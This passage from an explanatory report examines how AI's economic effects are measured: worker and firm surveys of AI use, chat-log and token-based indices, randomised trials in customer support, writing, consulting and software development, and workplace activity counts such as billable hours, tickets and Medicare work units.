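Bick and colleagues measured AI use directly with the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They used four rounds from between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents, weighted to match the government's main household survey. Each worker typed in an occupation, saw its ten most important tasks according to O*NET, and ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average. Workers then ticked the tasks for which they regularly used generative AI.

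In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Use was spread across many occupations and tasks, but few had high rates. In over 80% of occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but only about one occupation in six had a rate above 70%. More than 40% of tasks had a usage rate above 20%, but under 3% had a rate above 50%. The highest rate for any task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

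Exposure scores only partly predicted these differences. Across occupations, an index by Felten and colleagues, which compares the abilities a job requires with what AI can do, explained the most variation in use, at 53%. ζ explained 50%, α explained 5%, and a 2018 measure designed for an earlier kind of machine learning explained less than 1%. Across tasks, ζ explained 44% of the variation. The table shows some of the largest gaps between actual use and the rate that ζ predicts.

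| Occupation or task | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
| Researching laws, precedents and other legal data | 28% | 50% |

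Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers face strict procedures and rules on confidential data, while executives can decide for themselves how to work. The figure for construction equipment operators may be due more to sampling error, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to qualify. At that size, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points.

AI use varies far more among people who do the same task than it does between tasks. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and the task and the worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Experience may account for more, since people who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. However, keen users may simply have started earlier. Exposure scores don't capture these differences between workers,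 because they give every paralegal the same score regardless of how much each one uses AI.

### Why the chat logs disagree

The survey's task shares also correlated weakly with those from chat logs, at 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft, where 1 means perfect agreement. Correlations between the companies' figures were similarly low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

Bick and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how O*NET describes work, because many of its tasks combine an activity with a purpose. When an economics professor asks AI to analyse data for a paper, the matching O*NET task is "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier given only the chat will probably choose a data analysis task, which O*NET does not list for economics professors.

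Classifiers assign conversations from many occupations to a few generic tasks. OpenAI's classifier put 15.1% of messages under editing written materials or documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Lawyers and researchers often edit, but O*NET includes their editing in drafting and research. The ten largest tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the three chat datasets and 22% in the survey.

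This error becomes serious when researchers use the tasks to infer which occupations use AI. Chats from lawyers, managers and students would inflate the figure for editors, while the figure for lawyers would be too low. The logs may be more reliable for studying activities such as writing or coding, regardless of who does them. Earlier rounds of the survey also found that people used AI most often for writing.

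The survey can also miss work that AI has taken over, because it measures use only among people who still do the task. Suppose a company employs ten data entry keyers and replaces eight with software that calls an AI model. The two who remain handle the cases the software cannot read, and report that they don't use AI. The survey would record no AI use in that company's data entry, although AI does most of it. The AI provider's records would include the software's activity but not the eight lost jobs. Low reported use among data entry keyers could therefore mean that AI has changed little or that it has already replaced the keyers it could replace.

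Respondents may also overlook AI that comes inside other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### Surveys of firms

Surveys of firms give much lower figures than surveys of workers. The Census Bureau's figure for firms was 18% in February 2026. Goldschlag notes that the Bureau surveys firms in panels of about 200,000, and only 10% to 15% of the firms respond.

Much of the gap arises because firm surveys usually count every firm equally, regardless of size. If ten companies with 500 employees adopt AI and ninety with five employees do not, 10% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2018, but the rate was 18% when weighted by employment.

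TechInformed reports that Census researchers found some firms that said they had not adopted generative AI although their workers used it for their tasks, and others that said they had adopted it although their workers did not. One respondent at each firm answered both questions, so the answers reflect what managers know about their staff.

The share of workers or firms using AI doesn't measure how much of their work involves it. Brookings cites a Gallup survey in which nearly 26% of US workers used AI daily or several times a week at the end of 2025, and another 19% used it less often. Nearly 65% of firms whose workers used generative AI limited it to one to three types of task. Goldschlag reports that 71% of firms that had automated tasks with AI had automated only a "small number". A rise in adoption from 18% to 36% of firms could therefore replace less labour than a few large firms expanding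 their use of AI from two tasks to twenty.

### Counting tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, typically a short word or part of one. AI providers count tokens to bill for them, so the data already exist and no survey is needed. Brookings proposes that US statistical agencies use them for a Generative AI Intensity Index. Providers would convert customers' usage into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", and report totals by industry and region. The index would show how heavily an industry uses AI, which a yes-or-no question about whether firms use it does not.

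Token counts are hard to use as a measure of work because the number of tokens per task keeps changing. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate that models' answers to benchmark questions become about 2.2 times as long each year. If a law firm asks the same 1,000 questions next year, its token count could more than double even though it does no more work. Converting tokens into a common unit would make different models comparable but would not remove this growth.

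Korinek and McKelvey try instead to measure AI's output, adjusted for quality. They estimate how much electricity US data centres use for AI, convert it into hours of chip time and value those hours at rental prices. By this estimate, spending on AI computing rose 142%, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. They assume half the computing goes to answering users' requests and half to developing models.

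Converting spending into output requires a price index. The lowest price per token for a given level of benchmark performance fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also became 2.2 times as long, so dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold fall in the price of an answer. Spending that grows 2.4-fold while prices fall 16-fold buys about 39 times as much. A similar method gives about ninefold growth in output from model development. The average of the two is a 24-fold rise, which gives the estimate of more than 2,000% growth a year.

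Most of that figure comes from the price index, and another index gives a very different result. Zhu estimates that prices per token, holding capability constant, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the same growth in spending would mean about 4 times as many quality-adjusted tokens, or 1.8 times as much output after the same correction for longer answers. Zhu did not establish that the price per completed task fell.

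Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model that reaches each performance level, so their estimate fits a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu relates the list prices of all the models on sale to their capability. Many firms stay with a model they know, so their actual gains probably lie between the two estimates.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that the quality gains would add 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 if they passed fully into final output, and call this an upper bound. Because their estimate is based on computing rather than sales, it includes free use of AI, which revenue figures leave out.

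### Volume of use and labour replaced

Suppose the legal team handles 100 contracts a year, and its AI tool processes 20,000 tokens for each, or 2 million in total. The lawyers spend 4 hours on each contract. The team then buys a tool that rereads every contract four more times to check its work, which raises use to 10 million tokens. If the lawyers still spend 4 hours on each contract, AI replaces no more labour than before. If they instead keep the original tool, come to trust it and spend only 2 hours on each contract, AI replaces another 200 hours of work a year with no increase in token use.

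Token use differs just as widely between occupations. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about better-paid occupations generally used more tokens. However, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. An index that used tokens as a proxy for the value of labour would rank these two occupations in the wrong order.

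Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The agents did not replace six employees for every one who remained. Code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Agents' hours are easy to add up, but the total includes hours that replaced no work because nobody had time to read or use the output.

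Usage volume is still useful for some questions. Where people use almost no AI, it cannot have replaced much labour, provided the records cover every provider and AI embedded in other software. Usage records are also available quickly. Anthropic's data showed tax-related conversations on 14 April at eight times their average level in May, while some government surveys take two years to publish. A consistent series for one product and one kind of task can show when a profession starts to use AI seriously, or to hand over whole tasks instead of asking questions.

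Brookings suggests that a surge of AI use in legal services could be an early sign of falling demand for lawyers. But AI use would also surge if lawyers used it to take on more cases or check their work more thoroughly. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A token count measures AI use at such a company but not the vacancies it decided not to fill.

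## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

A usage record may show that a lawyer ran a contract through AI, but not how long the review would have taken without it. A lawyer who reviews the same contract a second time already knows what is in it, so researchers compare groups of people, or groups of tasks, with and without AI.

### What a randomised comparison identifies

Suppose a law firm offers an AI tool to its 40 lawyers and 20 of them take it up. If those 20 then finish twice as many reviews as the others, the tool may have helped them, or the fastest lawyers may have signed up first. If the firm draws the 20 names by lottery, the two groups are alike on average before the tool arrives, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Any larger difference afterwards must come from the tool:

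Effect of access = average result of people offered the tool − average result of people not offered it

Some of the 20 will ignore the tool, so economists often calculate a second figure:

Effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference between the groups in the share of work done with the tool

If access to the tool raises output by 10% and lawyers use it for half their contracts, using it raises output by 20% on those contracts. This assumes that having the tool doesn't affect output on contracts where lawyers don't use it.

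Randomly assigning the AI tool does not help with measuring output. If the firm counts pages, it will get an unbiased estimate of the tool's effect on the number of pages. How much a trial can show about AI therefore depends on its outcome measure, and customer support has one of the best.

### Customer support

A support agent's work can be counted, because each customer brings a problem that the agent either solves or doesn't. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI assistant suggested replies and provided links to technical documents, and the agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The main measure was the number of issues resolved per hour, and the company also surveyed customers.

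The company did not randomise the main rollout, which took place mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents got the tool at different times because only two people could train them and the company's budget was limited. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change over the same months for agents without it.

In their data, a simple comparison would have overstated the tool's effect. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the agents who got the tool had already been resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. Adjusting only for date and location gives a gain of 24%. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record, and allowing for the experience they gained since, reduces it to 15%.

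Managers chose which agents went to training first, which could still distort the 15% estimate. They had less reason to base a whole team's start date on one agent's performance, so the researchers also estimated the gain using team start dates. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues an hour. The company had also randomised a pilot with about 50 workers. The researchers could identify only the 22 who got the tool, but those workers' gains were similar to the main estimate.

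The average conceals large differences between agents.

| Agents | Change in issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No gain |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No gain |

Customer support agents who had the AI tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. Some of this gain was learning, since agents who had used the tool still did better during outages than they had before they got it. Among the most skilled and most experienced agents, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations may have distracted these agents or tempted them to send an easy reply instead of writing a better one.

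Resolving 15% more customer problems per hour means the company needs about 13% fewer hours to resolve the same number. The data do not show whether it cut hours, because the researchers could not observe its hiring or wages.

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomised trial in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, 2,895 of them had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

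The trial found different effects on speed, customer ratings and repeat contacts. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but whole chats became only 1.1% shorter. Customers rated them 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale. Customers still came back with the same problem within three days after about 38% of chats, as often as before. Agents used the suggestions in roughly a quarter of their chats, so the estimated effects of actual use are about four times as large, though the effect on repeat contacts remains close to zero.

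Ratings improved with AI, but repeat contacts did not. Each measure captures part of the quality of the service, because customers value a quick and polite answer as well as a solution. However, customers rated only about 15% of chats, and those who rated a chat immediately may not yet have known whether their refund would arrive. Chat length is a poor guide to labour, since agents handled between two and three chats at once.

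Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats and took longer to reply. Alibaba's sample left out agents with more than a year's experience, the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no gain, so the average gain for all its agents could well be lower.

### Writing and consulting tasks

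Press releases have no measure like the number of resolved issues, so researchers have to ask people to judge how good they are. The best-known early trials used this method to test AI tools that are now several generations old.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an experiment from January and February 2023. In it, 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and human resources staff, each received two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The others signed up for a document editor, so that both groups spent time on registration.

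Experienced people in the same occupations graded the quality of the texts without knowing which ones involved AI. Three of them graded each text from 1 to 7, as if they had received it at work, and earned bonuses for careful grading. Their grades correlated at only 0.44, so they often disagreed. Random disagreement makes the result less precise but does not favour either group, because a blind grader is as likely to be too harsh on one as on the other. A shared preference for polish, which also affects benchmarks, would shift the result without causing disagreement.

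People offered ChatGPT took 16 minutes to write a text, compared with 27 for the control group, and their grades were 18% higher. At that speed they could write 69% more texts an hour. Participants with low grades on the first task improved most. About 80% of those offered ChatGPT used it, and so did between 10% and 20% of the control group, so the figures understate the effect of using it.

Participants contributed little once they had ChatGPT. A third submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and their final versions scored no better than ChatGPT's raw output. The trial was therefore close to a benchmark of ChatGPT against professionals, and in these tasks ChatGPT replaced most of the participants' own writing.

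The tasks in Noy and Zhang's experiment required no knowledge of a particular company and no precise facts. ChatGPT was weak on both, so leaving them out of the score makes the gain look larger than it would be in a job. Noy and Zhang explain that fact-checking open-ended assignments would have exceeded their budget for graders. Participants rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 during the experiment. Two weeks later, those who used it in their real jobs rated it at 3.66.

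*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023, reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. After a task that measured their starting level, some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Senior people at the firm had designed the tasks to resemble real assignments.

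On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and delivered better solutions than those without it. On a complex managerial task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution.

The two kinds of task seemed about equally hard to the consultants, who relied too much on GPT-4 where it was wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary of AI's competence the jagged frontier. GPT-4's average effect depends on the mix of tasks, as benchmark scores do, so no single percentage describes its effect on consulting. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and tasks that GPT-4 got wrong may now be easy for them.

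### Experienced developers in 2025

Neither trial shows how AI affects people doing work they chose themselves, to their own standard. METR, the organisation that estimates AI time horizons, tested this with 16 experienced open-source software developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. It then measured how long each task took.

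According to METR (2026), developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet they believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

The trial had only 16 developers, all working on code they knew well, so it does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. Time alone also doesn't measure productivity. The developers decided when a task was finished, and a developer who adds more tests with AI's help takes longer but delivers more. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models had become much more capable since February, so a slowdown seemed plausible in the early months but much harder to believe by the time of writing.

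The 39-point gap between perceived and measured speed matters more for other research than the slowdown does, because surveys of workers and firms depend on people's impressions. People may be worse at judging time than at judging whether they used AI at all, so the gap casts little doubt on surveys of adoption but much more on statements such as "AI saves me a day a week".

### Felt speed and felt value

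Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can exaggerate what AI contributes, because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. Suppose a lawyer used to spend ten hours a week reviewing contracts, and with AI she finishes the same reviews in five. She spends the other five building a searchable archive of old contracts, which would have taken her 45 hours by hand and which her clients value as much as two hours of review.

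She does the reviews twice as fast with AI. Her whole week's work would have taken 55 hours without it, so by that standard she is 5.5 times as fast. The value of what she delivers has risen by 20%, from ten hours' worth of review to twelve. If she were asked in a survey how much faster she works with AI, she could give any of these answers.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in value was between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, depending on the wording of the question. The respondents also thought that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were mostly different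 people doing different work, so the trial does not prove the respondents wrong.

METR found other reasons to doubt the estimates. Only about 2% of the people it emailed answered. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains, although they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents each gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

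Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That looks consistent with large gains, but some respondents named more than their whole salary, and employers receive most of the value of their work. METR suggests a better test, in which researchers actually take the tools away from some respondents for a month.

### Losing the comparison group

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with better tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data very weak evidence on the size of the speed-up, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI.

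Recruitment is the first problem. Participants must agree to do about half of the tasks without AI, and more developers now decline. Those who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to do so. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

Developers who join choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% said they held back some because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

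For example, a developer might have 100 tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts 60 of them to 9 hours and the other 40 to 2 hours, which reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 620, or by 38%. If she holds back from the study 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining 70 take 700 hours by hand and 560 with AI, a reduction of 20%. If she holds back all 40, the reduction is 10%. Even if METR randomises the submitted tasks perfectly, its estimate will be far too small for her work as a whole.

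After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers did not finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This also harms the comparison. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they have to work without AI but complete similar ones when they can use it, the average time without AI looks too short because the completed tasks in the two groups are no longer alike.

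Finally, some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Counting the time spent waiting for the agent would make AI look slower than it was. Leaving out all of that time could make AI look faster than it was if the developer kept checking on the agent.

METR thinks that, on balance, these problems make its estimate a lower bound on the speed-up, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The size of the bias depends on how well developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they judge time well, but a developer who expects AI to save 18 hours on a 20-hour task would have to be badly wrong for the true saving to be small.

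METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback. Higher pay and shorter trials would persuade more people to work without AI, but they would cost more. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also ask each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the choice between tasks, but it would put off even more developers and require more participants to detect the same effect. The cost of any such comparison rises as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without costs $100 to observe in one group and $1,000 in the other.

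### From tasks to firm output

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, rather than running an experiment. They used the earlier year because too many developers in the year of adoption were using AI privately to provide a comparison group without AI. As a result, anything else that changed between the two years also counts as an effect of AI.

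The researchers checked that the two groups had similar trends before adoption, and that adopting coding tools without AI did not produce the same jump. For autocomplete, the earliest AI tool, they found a gain of about 40% in commits, which are bundles of saved changes. Field experiments with autocomplete tools had found a productivity gain of roughly 26%. The outcome measures may differ, but the 40% estimate could still be somewhat too high.

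The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what they would otherwise have produced.

| Stage of production | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

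A study that stopped at lines of code would find a seventeenfold gain, and one that stopped at releases would find 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with weak links, meaning that people still have to review, combine and publish what AI writes. If the human effort at a stage stays fixed, their model gives:

Growth in a stage's output = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

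A is the factor by which output grew at the previous stage, and θ is how strongly this stage depends on that output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a lack of human effort, with zero meaning not at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 and the previous stage produces 2.8 times as much, output at this stage grows by 24%. If the previous stage produced an unlimited amount, output at this stage would still grow by only 26%. Beyond a certain point, faster coding adds almost nothing unless review speeds up too.

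Release counts measure developers' output and can rise without users benefiting. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose by varying amounts, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the gain could be. The evidence therefore supports a moderate gain in published software up to early 2026 and no visible gain in how much people use it.

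Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a randomised trial with 515 fast-growing startups that could all use AI already. One group received information about how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mostly in product development and strategy, and completed 12% more tasks. They were also 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

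Revenue is a better outcome measure than a grader's score because it reflects customers' decisions to pay. However, the average doesn't show that the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Suppose each group has ten firms that would earn $100,000 apiece in revenue, and the information raises one firm's revenue to $1 million. Average revenue in the group that received the information is then 1.9 times as high, although nine of its ten firms gained nothing. A startup may also take some of its new sales from competitors, in which case national output rises by less than those sales.

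The trial measures the value of knowing where to use AI, not of having it, so it does not contradict METR's results or the GitHub data. It suggests that a firm can have the tools for some time before it finds profitable uses for them. Although the informed firms grew faster, their demand for labour did not change, and they sought 39.5% less outside investment. They may have avoided hiring people they would otherwise have needed, a form of substitution that a count of layoffs would miss.

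### What carries over to ordinary work

Most of these trials were short. The writing experiment took participants less than a morning, and Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks. Agents at Alibaba used the assistant more over time, so a longer trial might have found larger effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gain grew slightly in the second month and then held steady, but they had few observations from more than five months after agents got the tool. They also point to a possible long-term loss, because their assistant learned from the best agents' conversations. If those agents start to copy its suggestions, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from.

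A short trial also leaves jobs as they were. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the short run, in which firms take jobs and wages as given, from the long run, in which firms redesign jobs and wages adjust. Suppose a data scientist spends an hour each on finding data, analysing it and drafting a report. If AI does each step and she spends 20 minutes checking each result, her time falls from 180 minutes to 60. If the firm lets AI do all three steps in a chain and she checks only the report, her time falls to 20 minutes.

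The chain works only if AI gets every step right. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time, and the failures could cancel out the saving. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a chain worthwhile and cause a sudden jump in productivity. A trial will miss this jump if it ends before the jump happens or keeps the checks after every step.

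Fixed lists of tasks cause errors in both directions. Like benchmarks, they favour tasks with clear instructions, which suit AI. But they also exclude work that nobody would have attempted without AI, like the lawyer's archive, so they miss the value of that work.

Prices and staffing do not respond during a trial either. With the tool from *Generative AI at Work*, a company with 1,000 support agents would need about 870 to resolve the same number of problems. As with the contract reviews, it would still need all 1,000 if quicker help led customers to send 15% more problems, and the experiment does not show whether they would. If rival companies also adopt the tool, prices may fall, and each company's gain in revenue could disappear even though its output stays higher.

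By the time results appear in a journal, the tools are often out of date. The software company introduced its assistant in 2020 and 2021, and the study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. The consultants used GPT-4, and their results appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Results from old tools usually understate what today's AI can do. They can also mislead about who gains. An assistant that suggests replies helps new agents most, but a system that answers customers on its own could replace them.

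The last difficulty is that one worker's use of AI can slow down colleagues. Support agents work individually, so one agent's gain does not slow down another. But software developers review each other's code, and a partner has to read a lawyer's longer drafts. A trial that gives AI to half of such a team can produce the wrong answer even with perfect randomisation and an accurate count of output.

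Suppose 20 developers each work 40 hours a week. A change takes 3 hours to write and 1 hour for a colleague to review, and the team shares reviews equally, so everyone writes 10 changes a week and reviews 10. A tool then halves the writing time for a random half of the team. Those developers write 17.8 changes each, which means more code for all 20 to review. The developers without AI have less time to write and finish only 8.9 changes each. A researcher comparing the two groups would report that AI doubles output. If all 20 developers get the tool, each writes 16 changes, 60% more than without it.

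## Activity counts inside firms

Few firms can run a randomised trial each time their tools change, but they need monthly figures to set pay, staffing and budgets. Most therefore rely on activity counts, which are counts of visible steps in the work, such as hours billed or tickets closed. The firm's software records these steps anyway, so the figures cost almost nothing and are available immediately. For a long time they were also a fair guide to effort in many jobs, because a person had to do each step, such as writing every line of code.

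### Paying for what the firm can count

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) asked how a firm should pay people when it can measure only some parts of their job. In the simplest case, a worker divides the week between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The worker will do some of both only if:

Pay for an extra hour on task 1 = pay for an extra hour on task 2

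If an extra hour earns more on one task than on another, the worker gains by moving time to the better-paid task. A firm cannot pay for a task it cannot measure, so a bonus for a measurable task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores could raise the scores but weaken curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A firm may therefore do better to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, provided that people do a reasonable amount of work without one.

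AI can strengthen this effect even if the firm doesn't change its pay scheme. Suppose a law firm pays lawyers a $100 bonus for each contract they review. If each review takes 10 hours, the bonus is worth $10 an hour. If AI cuts that to 4 hours, the bonus is worth $25 an hour, while an hour spent training a junior colleague still earns no bonus.

Activity counts used as targets are subject to Goodhart's law. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity* quotes its better-known wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a later version of an observation the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 about monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. Programmers under such targets can split their work into tiny changes, inflate their estimates of how hard a job is, or close bugs without fixing them.

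A count can also stop tracking effort or value without anyone gaming it, because AI makes the counted item nearly free to produce. Suppose a report takes 8 hours at $100 an hour, so a manager commissions only reports worth at least $800. Ten a year qualify, each worth $1,000. AI then cuts the cost of a report to $5, and the manager commissions another 90 worth $50 each. The number of reports rises tenfold, but their total value rises only 45%, from $10,000 to $14,500.

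### Hours, code, tickets and relative value units

The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI (2024) requires lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spend, so work done by AI does not add to their billable hours. But AI still breaks the link between hours and results. Consider an associate who has to bill 1,800 hours a year and spends 1,000 of them reviewing 100 contracts. With AI, the reviews take 400 hours, which leaves her 600 short of her target. She can review another 150 contracts, if clients have them, or spend six more hours rereading each of the original 100, and her firm will record 1,800 hours either way.

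The target also gives her a reason to avoid the tool, so low AI use among lawyers may be due more to how firms pay them than to what the tool can do.

Counting lines of code was a flawed way to measure programmers' work long before AI. According to Third Bit, Apple managers in the early 1980s tracked how many lines the programmer Bill Atkinson wrote. He replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter and faster method and reported his output as −2,000.

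AI usually raises line counts. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that developers in METR's early-2025 trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although they took longer. Counting pull requests instead removes some of this padding, but a programmer can inflate that count by splitting one change of 1,000 lines into ten changes of 100.

Tickets closed is the usual count in customer support and IT. A ticket is the record of one request, and it closes when somebody marks the problem as solved. Imagine that 1,000 customers each have a problem, and 20% of replies fail and bring the customer back with a new ticket until a reply works. The team closes 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250 tickets. If an AI system answers instead and 40% of its replies fail, it closes 1,000 ÷ 0.6 = 1,667 tickets for the same 1,000 problems, a third more even though the service is worse.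 Tickets from customers who give up also count as solved, so the number of tickets could overstate or understate the number of solutions.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, gives each of doctors' services a number of work relative value units (RVUs), based on how long the service typically takes and how demanding it is. Many hospitals also use these units to set doctors' pay. RVUs are a better measure of work than hours, because a radiologist who reads a scan in half the time earns the same number of units.

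However, the values rest largely on surveys in which doctors estimate their own time, and they go out of date as methods improve. Medicare's fee rule for 2026 therefore includes an efficiency adjustment that cuts the work units by 2.5% for most services that doctors do not bill by time, though office visits and some others are exempt. Medicare calculated the 2.5% by adding up five years of a productivity adjustment based on TFP growth across the whole private business economy, not by timing doctors.

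A radiologist who reads the same scans in 2026 as in 2025 will record 2.5% fewer units. A hospital that measures output in these units would see radiology's output fall, both from one year to the next and relative to departments that mostly do office visits. Medicare also raised its standard payment per unit by 3.3% in 2026, so it pays about 0.7% more for the work part of each scan despite the lower unit count.

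AI can also raise the number of work units recorded. A routine follow-up visit is worth 1.30 work units and the next level up is worth 1.92. If AI software writes a fuller note that justifies the higher level, the doctor is credited with 48% more units for the same visit. Some of that increase may be correct, because doctors may already have been giving the more complex care without recording it.

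### Three values for one port

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model working at once at the peak. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives enough detail to value the job in three ways.

Valuing the port by lines of code gives a very large figure, but it isn't clear which lines to count. The original program had 535,496 lines without comments, or about 49,000 for each of the port's 11 days. The port added more than a million lines, and by July the Rust code had about 780,000. The choice of count can make the same work look almost twice as large.

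A second way is to estimate what the work would have cost if people had done it. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, that comes to $900,000. The AI cost around $165,000 at list prices, plus 11 days of Sumner's time. The human cost might be higher. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take over two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

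But according to Bun, the team would never have paid people to do the port. The realistic alternative was to keep the old program and go on fixing its bugs. In that case the port replaced no paid labour, although an engineer would have needed three years to do it. A forecaster who added up the human labour such projects would have required would greatly overstate how much work AI had replaced.

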